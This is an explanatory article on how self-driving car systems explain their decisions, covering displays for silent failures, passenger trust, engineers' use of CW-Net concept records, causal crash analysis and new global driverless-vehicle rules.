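If a car detects its own problem, an alarm can prompt the driver to take over. In a silent failure, the car misses a hazard and gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the hazard without help.

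*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the simulator experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether displays help with silent failures. The 48 participants were ordinary drivers, with an average age of about 28, who supervised a simulated car with driver assistance. They were in four groups of 12. One group saw no extra information, one saw boxes and labels around the objects the car had detected, one saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and one saw both the boxes and the line. The displays appeared on the windscreen, over the view of the road.

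Each participant experienced six silent failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The box that should have marked the pedestrian was missing, and the green line ran straight through where the pedestrian was walking. Participants took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events the researchers analysed, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare.

After each event, participants rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the car. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

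| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No clear difference |
| Planned path | No clear difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No clear difference | 20.8 points higher |

The awareness ratings ran from 2.3 to 7 and the trust ratings from 0 to 91, so the changes in trust were considerable.

Wang and colleagues found no direct effect of any display on whether drivers took over successfully. But drivers who reported higher awareness succeeded more often, and the data fitted a model in which the displays help by raising awareness. The model's direct and indirect estimates add up to an overall effect on success of about 0.44 for showing detected objects, −0.02 for showing the planned path and 0.19 for showing both, where zero means no effect. The margin of error on each direct estimate is between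 0.6 and 0.7, so even the display of detected objects may not have helped.

The awareness ratings may also reflect how the event ended. Participants already knew the outcome when they gave them, and somebody who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware than somebody who has not. With only 12 people per display, the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it is weak evidence for or against such displays.

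### Reading a display while watching the road

The best display depends on which part of the car has failed. In the simulator, the car had not detected the hazard, so a missing box was a useful clue. In the CW-Net cyclist test, the perception system had detected the cyclist but the planner ignored it, so a box around the cyclist would have been falsely reassuring. The planned path and the low BIKE reading were the useful clues in that test.

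In the simulator, people who saw both the objects and the plan rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than people who saw only the objects. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fuller display was too much to take in. A driver who doesn't know in advance which part of the system will fail would still want to see both. CW-Net's dashboard shows the objects, the planned path and a set of percentages, and the driver has to look away from the road to read it.

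Glancing at a dashboard rarely matters on an empty track, but drivers in the simulator took over with about a second to spare, and a glance at the wrong moment could have used up nearly all of it. According to The Rundown AI, the CW-Net researchers also caution on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car must not distract the driver.

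Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, argue that a car should explain itself mainly when the driver has missed something. When the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation could prevent an accident if the driver has not seen the pedestrian, but otherwise it only adds to the driver's workload. They propose using cameras that track the driver's gaze to tell these cases apart, but have not yet tested whether this improves takeovers.

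A car with CW-Net could similarly sound a tone when the perception system lists a cyclist, the planned path runs close to that cyclist, and the BIKE reading stays low. But the first two conditions already justify an alarm, because such a path is dangerous whatever the concept readings are. The BIKE reading would help explain the danger but add little to the warning.

Concept readings are probably more useful to a safety driver between hazards than during one. A driver who has learned that the planner ignores cyclists can slow down well before the next cyclist, without having to read anything at the last second. The preprint's test car also carried a support engineer, who could watch the percentages for the driver and report that BIKE had stayed near zero before the car approached another cyclist.

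A display could also make drivers slower to act. In another simulator study, described in UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?*, drivers who chose to take over from an automated car reported lower trust in it and looked more at the control that switches the automation off. If low trust prompts people to take over, a display that raises trust could delay them. The study does not establish that low trust caused the takeovers, since taking over might itself have lowered trust. Still, it is a reason to worry about the planned-path display, which raised trust in a car that had just failed to respond to a hazard.

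### What passengers can do with an explanation

MIT News writes that a driver or passenger may need to react quickly to prevent a collision. But a passenger in a robotaxi with nobody behind the wheel is not expected to drive. The passenger decides whether to worry, whether to contact the company, and whether to ride again. Passengers usually have plenty of time for these decisions, so they could read a longer explanation than a safety driver could.

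The published accounts of CW-Net do not report a trial with robotaxi passengers. Only a test crew used it in a moving car, and the online participants watched from elsewhere. Any benefit to passengers is therefore a prediction based on other research.

The effect of explanations is hard to predict because one that helps an engineer may only frighten a passenger. Suppose a robotaxi stops on an empty street and its screen reads "approaching stopped vehicle". An engineer learns something about the planner from this, while a passenger learns that the car is reacting to a vehicle that isn't there and that the passenger can do nothing about it. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask whether the anxiety that explanations cause could outweigh their benefits.

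Studies with recorded drives suggest that showing people what a self-driving car's software detects and predicts does not reliably change their trust. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) ran two online studies for *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*. In one, 76 people watched videos of a drive through a busy German city, with and without markings for what the software had detected and what it predicted pedestrians would do. In the other, 22 people uploaded their own videos of scenes they thought would be hard for a self-driving car, which the software also marked. The markings did not significantly change people's trust in either study, though they raised awareness ratings in the second.

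Earlier experiments that Jansen and colleagues review went in several directions:

| Experiment | What people saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues (2015) | Why the car acted, or how | Highest with the reasons why |
| Ha and colleagues (2020) | Written reasons for the car's actions | Higher when risk was low, but highest with no explanation when risk was high |
| Colley and colleagues (2022) | The car's planned path | Lower |
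| Peintner and colleagues (2022) | The car's confidence about pedestrians, as a bar or a percentage | Lower |
| Colley and colleagues (2024) | The car's planned path, with its uncertainty | Higher |

The result from Peintner and colleagues is the most relevant to CW-Net's dashboard, which also uses percentages. People trusted the car less and took longer to interact with it when they saw its confidence. A concept probability is slightly different, since 60% for "close to cyclist" describes a situation, not how sure the car is of driving safely. Passengers could easily mistake it for the car's confidence in its driving.

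The aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting a car as much as its abilities justify. If people trusted a car too much before, an explanation that lowers their trust has worked. Most of these experiments measured how much people trusted the car, but not whether that trust was justified. An earlier study by Omeiza and colleagues, which Jansen and colleagues also review, partly separated the two. In that study, explanations of why things happened made people better at predicting the car's next action but did not directly increase their trust.

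The silent-failure experiment is the clearest warning about too much trust. The car had failed in every event that participants rated, yet people who could see its planned path trusted it more than people who saw nothing. They may have been rating how open the display was more than how well the car drove. A passenger could make the same mistake with CW-Net, because a screen full of sensible driving terms looks like evidence that the car drives well.

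Jansen and colleagues also describe a study in a real vehicle that only appeared to drive itself. Colouring in the objects the car had supposedly detected made the car easier to understand and more pleasant to ride in. Both effects are worthwhile for a taxi company, but neither shows that people were right to trust the car.

Robotaxi users base their trust on much more than what a screen shows them. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026) found that their trust grew with repeated good rides, fell in bad weather and on complicated roads, and depended partly on confidence in government oversight. One passenger trusted the cars because "I more or less understand the current capability boundaries". CW-Net is meant to provide something close to this understanding, but a company could also explain such limits before the ride, rather than at an alarming moment on the road.

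Some complaints can be resolved only by better driving. Riders told Deng et al. that robotaxis wait until the vehicle ahead has fully pulled away, which gives other drivers time to cut in. A screen could make the delay easier to understand but would not shorten it.

For blind passengers, a spoken explanation may replace what others learn by looking out of the window. Blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) were used to trusting drivers they couldn't see, and one said that such a car "might as well be driverless". Their confidence depended partly on timely explanations and consistent behaviour. A false label would harm blind passengers most because, unlike sighted passengers, they can't check the road when they hear "approaching stopped vehicle". If CW-Net's labels are wrong as often as they were in the preprint, reading them aloud would be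 a bad idea.

### From a concept record to a repair

Engineers have the most to gain from CW-Net, because they have time to check a reading and can change the planner afterwards. They can also record more than fits on a dashboard. Recording ten concepts for all 146 candidate trajectories, ten times a second, would produce 14,600 numbers per second. At four bytes each, that is about 210 megabytes per hour, far less than the car's camera recordings.

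The main advantage of such a record is that engineers can search it. In an invented example, they search a month of test drives for every moment when the car braked, ASV was above 80%, and the perception system listed no stopped vehicle nearby. The search finds 60 stops, 45 of them beside empty bus bays. Without the concept record, the engineers could have searched for unexplained braking, but they would have had to watch each recording to guess what the stops had in common.

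The pattern suggests that the planner may associate bus bays with stopped buses. Before testing this hypothesis, the engineers should check the times the car passed an empty bay without braking. If ASV was just as high then, it probably doesn't explain the stops. If it was lower, they can replay the 45 recordings with the bays deleted from the map and see whether the planner still brakes.

The engineers' next step depends on the result. If deleting the bays makes the planner drive on, its training data may contain too few recordings of people driving past empty bays, and the engineers can add more. If the planner still brakes, the cause is something else at those places, such as the shape of the kerb, and the engineers need a new hypothesis. If the map wrongly marks the bays as the end of the lane, they should correct the map, which would be a better repair than any amount of extra training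 data. In each case, they can test every later version of the planner on the 45 recordings, together with recordings of bays that do contain a bus.

According to MIT News, Kenny describes this use of CW-Net as feedback that "lets you test the system during deployment". This feedback would work even if many labels were wrong, as long as the errors were consistent. A false ASV reading at 45 bus bays is a useful pattern, but random readings would produce only a long list of places to check.

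### Explaining a crash by running it again

Researchers at King's College London have developed a way to explain a failure without looking inside the planner. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) take a simulated crash, remove some of the obstacles and run the simulation again. The explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on its own.

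Suppose a car swerves left around obstacle A, passes B and hits C. The car passes C safely when C is alone on the track, but still hits it when A is there too. The explanation is then A and C, because the crash doesn't require B. If removing A made the car hit B instead, that would not count as the same crash. The method also leaves out obstacles the car had not yet seen when it crashed.

Trying every combination takes a long time because the number doubles with each obstacle the car has seen. Ten obstacles have 1,024 combinations. Elimelech and colleagues therefore begin with a fixed number of runs in which they remove obstacles at random. When removing a set of obstacles prevents the crash, and no smaller set within it does, each one in the set receives a degree of responsibility:

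$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{\text{number of obstacles in the set}}$$

An obstacle has a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and ½ if one other obstacle must be removed too. The program then puts the obstacles back in order of responsibility until the crash happens again. It can then look for a smaller explanation among these restored obstacles.

The researchers tested this on 32 crashes of a simulated car controlled by a neural network. The table gives the median number of simulation runs. Of the guided runs, 200 were spent on random removals.

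| Obstacles on the track | Trying every combination | Guided search | Guided search without the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 |

The full guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, typically two or three obstacles. Without the last step, the explanations contained five to eight. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026) reports a saving of "orders of magnitude", but the totals do not support this. The full guided search needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search when there were 15 obstacles, and more runs when there were six. Even the fastest setting, which used 100 random removals and skipped the last step, reduced the number of runs by only about a factor of ten. The saving exceeds a factor of 100 only if the random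 removals are left out of the total.

In this first version, an obstacle was either present or absent, but a crash might also depend on an obstacle being half a metre too far to the left. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the program move obstacles as well as remove them, and takes into account how large a change is needed to avoid the crash. In tests on two driving simulators, the new method guided the search better than the original.

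The King's method and CW-Net would explain the incidents on Motional's track differently. If a simulator could reproduce the stop at the traffic cone, the King's method would show that the car still stopped with the cone removed. If the car also stopped with every other object removed, the explanation would contain no objects. That would rule out the cone more thoroughly than the track test did. But the method treats the shape of the road as fixed, so it could not test whether the road caused the stop, while CW-Net's ASV reading suggested where to look next.

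In the cyclist case, the King's method would probably identify the cyclist as the cause of the stop, because without a cyclist the car should drive on. That explanation is true of the whole car, but it would hide the fault in the planner. The engineers could run the planner alone, without the backup systems, but they would need a reason to do so, which the low BIKE reading provided.

Unlike a concept reading from the parallel version of CW-Net, the King's method tests causes. It also works on any planner, including the end-to-end models that Motional now uses. But it depends on the simulator and assumes that the same scene always leads to the same result, and a simulated car may not repeat a failure that happened on a real road. Engineers could use the two together, searching concept records for suspicious stops and then removing objects to find out what caused them.

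### Whether the law could require explanations

Tomov writes that as regulators ask for more transparency, technology like CW-Net "could transition from research to a requirement". Regulators are asking for more, and on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan drafted the rules together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

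The rules take effect in January 2027. They require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, monitor them continuously and record data, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). People's Daily's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have audited procedures for managing safety over a vehicle's whole life. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on China.org.cn, also lists safety documentation among the requirements. It reports that China is preparing a national standard with more training and information for users, to prevent misuse and excessive trust.

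None of these reported duties is a duty to explain an individual decision. The stop for the cyclist illustrates the difference:

| Duty | What the company would have to provide | Whether it needs concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Record data | A log showing when the car braked and which system braked it | No |
| Prove safety | Evidence that the car reliably stops for cyclists | No |
| Inform users | A description of what the car can and cannot do | No |
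| Explain a decision | The reason the planner chose a path towards the cyclist | Concepts are one way to do it |

A company could meet the first three duties with a planner that nobody can interpret. The law doesn't require concept records, but they might help the company comply, since an auditor who asks how it looks for hidden faults would probably be impressed by a searchable record of them.

Existing American and European rules follow the same pattern. In the US, a 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the vehicles to record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, but the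 European Commission must take the act's transparency requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules, so Tomov's prediction could come true in Europe that way.

A law that required only an explanation would not necessarily favour CW-Net. A company could comply by having a language model write a plausible sentence after every stop, which would be cheaper and easier to read. To get causally faithful explanations, a regulator would have to specify a test. For example, it could require a company to change the stated reason in a recorded scene and show that the planner's choice changes as a result.
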